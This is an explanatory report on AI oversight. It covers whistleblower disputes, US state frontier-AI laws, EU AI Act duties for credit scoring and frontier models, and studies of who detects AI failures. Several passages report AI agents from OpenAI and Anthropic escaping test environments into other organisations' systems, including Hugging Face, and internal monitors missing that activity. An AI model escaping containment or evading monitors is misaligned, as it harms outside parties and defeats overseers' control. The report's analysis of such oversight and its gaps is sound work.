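Outside assessors depend on what employees are willing to tell them. On 9 October 2026, five weeks before it announced its embedded assessors, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the company said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

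The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared that what OpenAI had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public evidence does not settle who is right. A company that holds dangerous research and trade secrets has to enforce rules about who may share them, including for safety researchers. But employees who help outside evaluators need to know exactly what they may share. If they think they could be fired for a mistake, the cautious ones will say less, and the evaluators will not know what they have missed.

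OpenAI's written protections for staff who raise concerns were weak before the dispute. In its framework, OpenAI invites any employee to raise concerns but did not promise to protect them from retaliation, so SaferAI gave the company 25% for encouraging staff to speak up. Anthropic, which makes that promise, scored 90%. An internal auditor who answered to the board could have investigated the three cases and told directors whether the rules were clear and whether managers had applied them fairly.

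### What state law requires

US states have started to make some of these voluntary practices mandatory. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of that year. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describe their main requirements.

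| State | Main duties of large frontier developers |
|---|---|
| **California** | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
| **New York** | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| **Illinois** | Duties similar to New York's, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 |

SaferAI adds that California's law requires frameworks to cover internal use as well as release. In May 2026 OpenAI responded with a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for California and the European Union, though OpenAI (2026) says the older framework remains the foundation of its approach. The new framework covers harm from a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, a much lower threshold than the company had set for itself. It covers internal use only "in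 some cases", where a model might get around human oversight. The legal department oversees changes to the framework, and the chief compliance officer is among those who can propose them, so the law has given the company's ordinary compliance staff a part in work that its safety teams used to do largely alone.

None of these duties gives a state official a say over a particular release. The states rely on publicity and modest fines. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, but the law applies only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

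California can also fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework. This gives the company's promises some force, but gives its lawyers a reason to keep them vague. Writing "we will pause" creates a legal risk that "we may consider pausing" avoids.

The Illinois audits could correct this if auditors judge whether a company's safeguards work. If they check only whether the company followed its own framework, as Anthropic's yearly outside review does, the company with the vaguest framework will pass most easily.

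## EU rules that require checks before and after release

US state laws mainly require frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers many more kinds of firm and requires checks both before a system goes into use and throughout its use. The Act gives firms much more freedom over which part of the organization does the checks than over when to do them.

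The EU AI Act's most detailed duties concern high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. A **provider** develops such a system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A **deployer** uses a system in its work. A bank that buys a credit-scoring system is a deployer, and a bank that builds and uses its own is both a provider and a deployer.

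### One credit-scoring system, two firms

If a software company sells twelve banks a system that scores applicants for personal loans, the Act divides the work between the company and each bank.

| | Software company (provider) | Bank (deployer) |
|---|---|---|
| **Before use** | Identify and reduce risks, test the system, run a quality management system (Articles 9 and 17) | Assess the effects on fundamental rights, appoint competent overseers (Articles 27 and 26) |
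| **During use** | Collect and analyse performance data (Article 72) | Monitor the system, keep its logs, tell applicants about it (Article 26) |
| **After a serious incident** | Report, investigate and correct (Article 73) | Tell the company immediately, then the authorities (Article 26) |

Under the European Commission's *Article 9*, the company must look for foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Those rights include protection from discrimination, so unfairly refusing a group of good applicants is a risk in itself, whereas US bank guidance covers only financial consequences.

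The company must test the system before sale, against measures and thresholds that it has set in advance. For example, it might test the system on past borrowers who repaid their loans, and require that the refusal rate for any group be no more than 3 percentage points above the average. If the system would have refused 6% of these borrowers overall but 15% of those with a gap in employment, it fails. Setting thresholds in advance stops the company from choosing a standard to fit the result, though it can still choose a lax one.

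The European Commission's *Article 17* requires a quality management system, with written procedures for areas such as design, testing, data and records. The system must include an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff in each area. A draft standard from October 2025 turns the article into controls that firms can audit, according to CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*. For credit scoring, the company then certifies its own compliance without needing an outside body to approve the system.

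*Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a legal commentary, explains that a bank must assess the system's likely effect on fundamental rights before using it. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the bank must also make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative. But the article does not require the bank to test the system's accuracy on its own applicants. Hospitals that did not test the accuracy of Epic's sepsis alert on their own patients did not find out how poorly it worked for them.

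The European Commission's *Article 72* requires the company to actively gather performance data once the system is in use. The company can notice some faults more easily than any one bank can. Suppose each bank receives 40 applications a month from one region and the system should refuse 20% of them, or 8, but refuses 12. Chance alone typically shifts the number by about 2.5, so a single bank could easily dismiss the difference. Across all twelve banks, the system refuses 144 people instead of 96, and chance would typically account for only about 9 of the extra 48. The company can see this only if the banks send their figures. The Act requires them to inform the company "where relevant", so the company would be wise to put data sharing in its contracts.

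Each bank must keep the system's logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it. Defaults can take a year to appear, so a bank that kept logs for only six months would delete them before it knew which scores were wrong.

If a bank has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the company and the authorities and suspend use. US guidance leaves that decision to the bank.

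artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives the company at most 15 days to report a serious incident, counted from when it or the bank becomes aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents also include breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The Commission's draft guidance would limit these to significant interference on a large scale, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. One of its examples is credit scoring that excludes people who have names from certain regions or live in certain places. It is less clear whether the 520 applicants wrongly refused by the lender in the opening example would be enough.

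The 15-day reporting period begins only when somebody notices the problem, and noticing it still depends on monitoring. That lender took half a year to see the pattern, so a reporting deadline would have made little difference to most of the people it refused.

After reporting, the company must investigate and correct the fault. Until it has informed the authorities, its investigators may not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause. A company that wants to roll back quickly should therefore save a copy of the faulty version first.

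### What banks can handle through existing governance

A bank that builds its own credit model can comply with the EU AI Act without a separate AI department. Article 9 lets it combine AI risk management with the risk procedures that other EU law already requires. Article 72 lets it add post-market monitoring to an existing system that gives equivalent protection.

Article 17 goes further by treating a bank that complies with EU rules on internal governance as having a quality management system, except for risk management, post-market monitoring and incident reporting. The exemption covers the accountability framework, so banking law governs who is responsible for what. It requires clear lines of responsibility and prevents executives from removing the head of the risk function without approval from the board in its supervisory role. This protection is stronger than any that Article 17 gives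 a reviewer at a software company.

A bank that buys its model gets a similar concession. It meets the monitoring duty in Article 26 by following the governance rules that already apply to banks. The concession mentions only monitoring, so the bank probably still has to suspend a dangerous system and report incidents.

These concessions favour embedded oversight and avoid a lot of duplicate paperwork. Their weakness is that bank governance rules aim largely at keeping banks solvent. A bank could satisfy those rules by monitoring a bought model closely for unexpected defaults, without ever checking whether the model wrongly refuses applicants. A bank that builds its own model has less room to skip that check because it must still manage risks to fundamental rights under Article 9.

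If a bank provides its own system and other EU law already imposes equivalent reporting duties on it, Article 73 requires it to report only breaches of fundamental rights. This limit matters little for credit scoring, because the most likely serious incidents are unfair refusals, which are breaches of that kind.

### What applies in December 2026

Banks do not yet have to do most of this. EU lawmakers postponed the main high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates the change to 27 July 2026, six days before the duties would have begun.

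The postponement covers only part of the Act's third chapter, as Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows. Articles 72 and 73 are in another chapter and formally took effect on 2 August 2026. They probably have little practical effect yet, because they concern high-risk systems and the rules that define those systems have been postponed. The Commission has until September 2027 to publish a template for monitoring plans, which could leave firms only three months to use it.

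A credit-scoring system already on the market when the duties begin is covered only if its design later changes significantly. A company that started selling its system in November 2027 could therefore keep it outside the high-risk rules for years. If the company then found that the system was unfairly refusing people credit, it would have a reason to make a small patch instead of a thorough redesign.

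The rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, are further along. Providers have had duties since August 2025, but they have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026) reports that officials can demand technical records, examine models, question staff and order changes. The Commission has also opened confidential channels for employees to report violations, so worried staff have an alternative to persuading their managers or talking to an outside evaluator.

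### Four responsibilities for frontier models

Providers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm such as cyberattacks or loss of control. The Act also requires them to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*).

The safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how these companies should organise the work, which the Act does not prescribe. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Companies sign it voluntarily and can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

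Signatories to the Code must define four responsibilities and assign them to suitable levels of the company. The Code describes one arrangement that is sufficient to meet this requirement, and that arrangement closely resembles the three lines model.

| Responsibility | Who holds it in the Code's arrangement | Nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| **Oversight** of how the company manages systemic risk | A committee of the board or another independent body | The board |
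| **Ownership** of the risks and the response to incidents | Executives who run research and products, and managers under them | First line |
| **Support and monitoring**, including risk assessments | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products | Second line |
| **Assurance** that the process is adequate | A head of internal audit or equivalent, with outside help where appropriate | Third line |

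The Code is stricter about the second line than the Institute of Internal Auditors, which accepts that second-line staff may take part in management's decisions. Under the Code, the executive in charge of monitoring cannot also run the research that creates the risk.

The Code is weaker on the third line, internal audit. It lists internal auditors among those who may provide assurance "if available", and companies may adopt a different arrangement from the one it recommends. This is a large concession to current practice, since most of the safety frameworks SaferAI scored did not mention internal audit.

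The Code also allows a signatory to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise, it must take measures such as withholding, restricting or withdrawing the model. It must also explain to the AI Office how it decided to proceed. An official could therefore ask whether the chief executive overruled the risk officer, which OpenAI's public statements about Astra did not make clear.

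### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office started using its powers within weeks. By 29 August it had sent requests for information to more than 30 providers, according to a Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026). The requests covered subjects including security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

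Two of the providers were OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken out of test environments and into other organisations' systems that summer. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed the inquiries in October. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient.

According to a Bloomberg report described by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. A fine could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

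It may not have the authority to do so. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a provider places a model on the market or puts a system into service, according to Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The agents escaped during tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent that escapes during development as one put into service. Huxiu adds that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research before release.

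A Commission official told Euronews that the Commission "won't enforce in the testing phase". The official considers the Act enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened when OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaving a laboratory.

The comparison gives regulators a reason to care, but it is a weak basis for interpreting the exemption, which depends on whether the company has released the model rather than on where the harm occurs. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines that as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and neither company intended its agents to attack outsiders.

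The Commission has a better argument that the Act applies if a company was using the model for more than research. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover models never released to the public, and notes that an internal-only research model played the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face incident. One of the Act's recitals, which guide how courts read it, excludes a company's own model if the company uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights. That exclusion would probably cover a model that staff use only in experiments, unless it escaped and people's data were exposed, but it might well not cover a model that writes much of the code for the next commercial release.

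Officials could also focus on the models both companies already sell in the EU. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

Reporting raises the same difficulty. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident, but that similar future incidents may not be reportable. OpenAI did inform the AI Office. If the exemption is as broad as Scannell argues, the EU's checks before release will miss much of the period when a developer runs a powerful model on its own computers. California's law covers that period.

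### Who must be able to stop a system

A firm can carry out all the many tasks that the Act and the Code assign and still leave its reviewers powerless. How fair this criticism is depends on whether the firm uses the system or sells it.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires a bank that uses a credit-scoring system to give its overseers the "necessary competence, training and authority" and to suspend the system if it may be dangerous. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that overseers can interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. But Article 26 leaves the bank free to organise its own staff. A credit officer may have authority to override one applicant's score, while only the head of lending can suspend the whole system. If nobody can reach the head of lending, the bank has no practical way to meet its legal duty to suspend a dangerous system.

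The criticism is much stronger for the company that sells the system. Article 9 requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable" but doesn't specify who judges it. The accountability framework in Article 17 covers responsibilities but not powers. A company could make its validators responsible for testing, let its sales director approve the launch over their objections, and still have a framework that covers everything Article 17 lists. The Code has the same gap. It forbids a signatory to proceed if the risk is unacceptable, but its four responsibilities don't stop a chief executive from overruling a risk officer who considers the risk unacceptable.

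This flexibility has good reasons behind it. A company with five employees cannot easily maintain an independent reviewer with a veto. The firm is also liable no matter who made the decision, which gives directors a reason to listen to their reviewers. But a fine comes after the failure, too late to give reviewers the standing that JPMorgan's reviewers lacked.

It would help if firms named in their accountability framework who may refuse a launch and who may suspend a live system, and recorded each time someone overrules them. This would not dictate how firms organise themselves, and the bodies that write the technical standards for Article 17 could recommend it without a new law. Small companies could name the same person for both jobs, since the article already lets them apply its requirements in proportion to their size.

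## Who finds AI failures: a study of 480 incidents

The EU's monitoring rules assume that firms can find faults in their own AI systems after release. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, looked for evidence of this in reports of 480 AI failures. By their count, firms' own monitoring detected 24 of the failures and outsiders detected the other 456. This split probably doesn't hold for AI failures in general, because of how failures get into the news and how Mumtaz and colleagues scored them.

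### How 1,365 records became 480

The cases came from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, mostly news articles, about AI systems that allegedly caused harm or nearly did. Anyone can submit an article, and editors review it and group articles about the same event into one record.

Mumtaz and colleagues began with 1,365 records. Keeping only incidents from 2020 to 2026 that were relevant to oversight after release left 1,123, and excluding malicious misuse and pure misinformation left 568. Two more rounds of manual review removed scams, impersonation, copyright disputes and other marginal cases. Most of these exclusions suit a study of how firms run their own systems, since a bank's monitoring cannot stop a fraudster who clones a voice with someone else's software. But the exclusions may also have removed cases like Grok's image tools, where users caused the harm and the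 company had left out safeguards.

Mumtaz and colleagues then scored the incidents against provisions from the EU AI Act, the EU's data protection law (GDPR), and a voluntary risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They automated the scoring by searching the reports and database fields for keywords. Words about recalls, suspensions or shutdowns, for example, counted as evidence that a firm had withdrawn its system. For each provision, they rated each incident as compliant, partly compliant, non-compliant or lacking enough evidence to judge.

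| Evidence sought | Rules | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring after release | EU AI Act | None in 77.1% of incidents |
| Formal report of a serious incident | EU AI Act | None in 82.9% of applicable incidents |
| Continuous monitoring | NIST | Found in 9.4% |
| Withdrawal or suspension of the system | NIST | Found in 57.5% |
| Assessment of the effects on data protection | GDPR | Found in 0.4% |

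Firms typically withdrew a system only after it had done harm and outsiders had put pressure on them, according to Mumtaz and colleagues.

Mumtaz and colleagues' main finding is that 21 of the 24 incidents detected by internal monitoring (87.5%) met or partly met the EU monitoring provision, compared with 24 of the 456 detected by outsiders (5.3%). A gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. They conclude that a firm able to make only one change should start with internal monitoring, though they warn that firms with good monitoring may also be better run in other ways.

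### A gap built into the scoring

Much of that gap comes from the method. The score for EU monitoring depended partly on keywords about monitoring and partly on how the fault was detected. If an article reported that a firm's monitoring had caught a fault, the incident went into the internal group, and the same fact helped it pass the test for monitoring. The statistical test rules out chance as an explanation for the gap, but it doesn't correct for this overlap.

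It is also unclear how Mumtaz and colleagues knew who had detected each fault. They list detection method among the database's fields, but *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) does not include it among the key fields. If Mumtaz and colleagues inferred it from the articles, the two measures overlap even more.

Some incidents also fit neither group. For example, the database includes the failings of Epic's sepsis alert, which were exposed by staff at a university whose hospital used it. They were outsiders to Epic but insiders at the hospital.

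### What the news leaves out

Articles about an AI failure seldom describe how the firm monitored the system, and firms rarely volunteer the information, so a firm with a large monitoring team could have scored as having none. Richards and colleagues examined 163 reports that the database's editors had tagged as responses to incidents. Only five were official statements in which a developer or user of the system openly acknowledged the problem, and even those lacked the technical detail that other firms would need to learn from it.

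Mumtaz and colleagues treated missing evidence inconsistently. Under the GDPR, they classed 92.2% of the 219 applicable incidents as lacking enough evidence to judge. Under the EU monitoring provision, they mostly counted missing evidence as non-compliance. If they had applied the GDPR approach to both, their main result would have been that the public cannot tell whether most of these firms monitored their systems. That is a problem for accountability, but it does not show that the firms failed to monitor.

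"Non-compliance" here also does not mean that a firm broke the law. The EU's monitoring duty had not yet taken effect when the study appeared. Many of the systems may never have been sold in the EU, since the database relies almost entirely on English-language media. Mumtaz and colleagues say their scores are no substitute for a legal judgement.

Nobody has checked the automated scores against expert judgement, which the paper leaves to future research. The results are also inconsistent, as the paper calls 77.1% the highest rate of non-compliance but gives 82.9% for another provision. Even careful people find this kind of coding hard. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) asked two people to label the responses to 300 incidents using a list of 32 response types, and the two chose exactly the same labels for only 81 incidents.

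The biggest distortion comes from faults that never reach the database. When a monitoring team finds a fault and fixes it the next day, usually no one writes an article about it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1% of the faults firms find themselves become public, compared with 50% of those outsiders find. The 24 internal cases would then represent 2,400 faults and the 456 external ones 912, so firms would have found about 72% of all faults themselves. Nobody knows the true percentages, and with other plausible values outsiders would still have found more faults than firms did. We can therefore infer very little from the 95% figure about how well monitoring works.

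### What survives

The number of incidents is more reliable than the percentages. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) argues that because people underreport harm from AI, a count from a public database is usually a reasonable lower bound. Even allowing for some miscoding, several hundred faults got past whatever checks the firms had before release and came to light through users, journalists, researchers, regulators or lawsuits. Even a firm with excellent dashboards will miss faults if it ignores these sources.

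Of the 45 incidents that met or partly met the monitoring provision, outsiders had detected 24. So even where the record contained some sign of monitoring, the firm found the fault first only about half the time. The study covers only faults that became public, and some of the firms may have started monitoring only afterwards, but the result is still a reason to be less optimistic about monitoring than the paper is.

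The 57.5% rate of withdrawal is less certain. Popchanovska and colleagues studied responses to incidents in three databases, including this one, and found a restriction or withdrawal in only 19.5% to 25.2% of the entries they could classify. They read only the first article linked to each incident, so they would have missed many later withdrawals. A keyword search, by contrast, can overcount withdrawals. An article saying that a school suspended a student because of faulty cheating-detection software could count as a withdrawal even if the school kept the software. The true share probably lies between the two results. Either way, correction after release happens often, but these studies did not measure how long people waited for it.

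### Evidence from inside firms

A firm's internal records include faults that never made the news. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, analysed Microsoft's incident tickets from June 2020 to February 2024, including hundreds of thousands related to generative AI. People reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, and automated monitors detected the rest. Those people included Microsoft's own engineers as well as customers, so the share found by outsiders was even lower, far below 95%.

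People reported only 13.7% of incidents in Microsoft's other cloud services. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the immaturity of the generative AI services. Nearly half were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from older ones. These monitors also had a higher false alarm rate, 11.0% compared with 3.8% for other services. Too many false alarms can defeat the purpose of monitoring, as Michigan's nurses found with the sepsis alert.

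Microsoft's monitors were best at detecting faults that are easy to measure. One of them, for example, raises an alarm if more than 4% of calls to a service fail within an hour, but a fluent wrong answer doesn't count as a failed call. Of the severe incidents that Chen and colleagues studied closely, 85.5% were slow or unavailable services or failed deployments, and only 14.5% were invalid output, which users often had to report themselves. The study is therefore better evidence about outages than about faults like ChatGPT's flattery or a loan model's unfair refusals.

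Engineers fixed incidents faster when monitors had found them than when people had reported them. One reason is that an automated alarm often comes with diagnostic data and a link to instructions for fixing the problem. The faults that people report may also be harder to fix. Chen and colleagues give only relative times, at the company's request, so readers cannot tell how many days a typical fault lasted.

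Cybersecurity firms do publish detection times, though these may not carry over to AI failures because intruders try to hide. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) says that victims detected 52% of the break-ins the company investigated in 2025, up from 43% the year before. Outsiders reported 34%, and the attackers announced 14%, often to demand a ransom. Intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days overall, 25 days when an outside party raised the alarm and nine when the victim found the intrusion. Outsiders may be slower, or they may be left with the intrusions that are hardest to find.

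AI developers' own monitoring also misses failures, even at companies with unusually strong technical staff. *Deviant Machines* (2026) collects examples from the agent break-outs of 2026. OpenAI's monitors covered 20% of the samples in the runs behind two reported cases, and Anthropic's first scan missed one of its four incidents. Outside researchers at Transluce later found activity that internal monitoring had missed, which moved the earliest known activity by such agents from May back to March, and possibly to November 2025.

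Firms may have no way of noticing some harms themselves. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that when the effects are spread over many people, detection can depend entirely on reports from those affected. They also note that AI has no widely used system for recording near misses, which other high-risk industries collect routinely. Faults that validators catch before launch are near misses, so without such records nobody can say what share of faults early review catches.

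Outsiders cannot easily fill these gaps. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) found that research by five leading AI companies increasingly concentrates on work before release, while the data on how their products behave in use stay inside the companies. A regulator could make progress by asking a sample of firms when each serious fault began, who found it and when it stopped.

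### An invented example: validation, monitoring or both

Until such data exist, a simple calculation can at least show which numbers matter. All the figures here are invented. Suppose a bank's lending system develops faults from time to time, and each one harms people every day until someone stops it. For each fault,

**expected people harmed = (1 − p) × r × T**

where *p* is the share of faults that validators catch before release, *r* is the number of people harmed per day, and *T* is the number of days until someone stops the fault. Let *r* be 50. If the bank does no monitoring, outsiders take 90 days to find a fault and get it stopped. With monitoring, it takes 10 days. Validators, if the bank has them, catch 70% of faults.

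| Checks | Faults that reach customers | Days until stopped | Expected people harmed per fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100% | 90 | 4,500 |
| Validation alone | 30% | 90 | 1,350 |
| Monitoring alone | 100% | 10 | 500 |
| Both, with independent misses | 30% | 10 | 150 |
| Both, with shared blind spots | 30% | 24 | 360 |

Monitoring alone removes more harm than validation alone here, even though it lets every fault reach customers. Validation removes 70% of the harm, while monitoring removes about 89% (1 − 10/90) by cutting the time from 90 days to 10. Validators would have to catch more than about 89% of faults to do better.

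That threshold depends on how quickly outsiders act. Users of a popular chatbot may expose a fault and force the company to stop it within 15 days. In that case, monitoring that takes 10 days removes only a third of the harm, so validation does better if it catches more than a third of faults. Outsiders may take years to act on a fault in a hospital alert they cannot observe, so monitoring is worth far more there.

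*T* runs until the fault stops, which may be after someone notices it. If the bank's monitors find a fault on day 10 but those with the authority to suspend the system don't do so until day 40, 2,000 people are harmed with monitoring alone, more than with validation alone.

The fourth row of the table assumes that a fault the validators missed is no harder for monitors to find than any other. This is often too optimistic, because validators and monitors may rely on the same data or the same definition of a fault. For example, a lender has no repayment records for the applicants it refused, so validators and monitors can both miss unfair refusals.

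Suppose instead that monitors take 24 days to stop the faults that validators miss, but only 4 days to stop those that validators would have caught. The average is still 10 days (0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 24), so 500 people are still harmed with monitoring alone. With both checks, only the faults that take 24 days to stop reach customers, and they harm 360 people (0.3 × 50 × 24). Adding validation to monitoring then prevents 28% of the harm rather than 70%, because validators mostly catch faults that monitors would have stopped within days. The bank would gain more by having validators look for other kinds of faults than by having them search harder for the same kinds.

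### What the formula omits

The formula counts each person harmed equally and assumes that stopping the fault is enough. A bank can reopen a wrongly refused loan application, but it cannot undo the eviction that may have followed. With monitoring alone, the system harms 50 people on the first day, however quickly anyone responds. If the harm is irreversible, as with Grok's sexualised pictures, the firm needs to prevent the first day's harm, which only a check before release can do.

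Validation also makes people who would benefit from the system wait. Suppose it delays the launch by 60 days, and a working system would help 10 people a day. Then 600 people miss out on that help. Validation would spare 3,150 people per fault at a bank with no monitoring, which easily justifies the wait, but at most 350 at a bank that already monitors well. If the release contained one fault, and the help and the harm mattered equally to people, the second bank would do better to launch and monitor. They seldom matter equally, though. For example, a wrongful refusal harms a loan applicant much more than a slightly faster decision helps.

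Finally, some faults appear only after release. A model may be accurate when validators test it and become inaccurate a year later as the mix of applicants changes. If half of all faults arise this way, validators who catch 70% of the rest catch only 35% overall. With validation alone, each fault then harms 2,925 people on average instead of 1,350. Periodic validation would catch some of the later faults, but a bank that validates once a year could take a year to find one.
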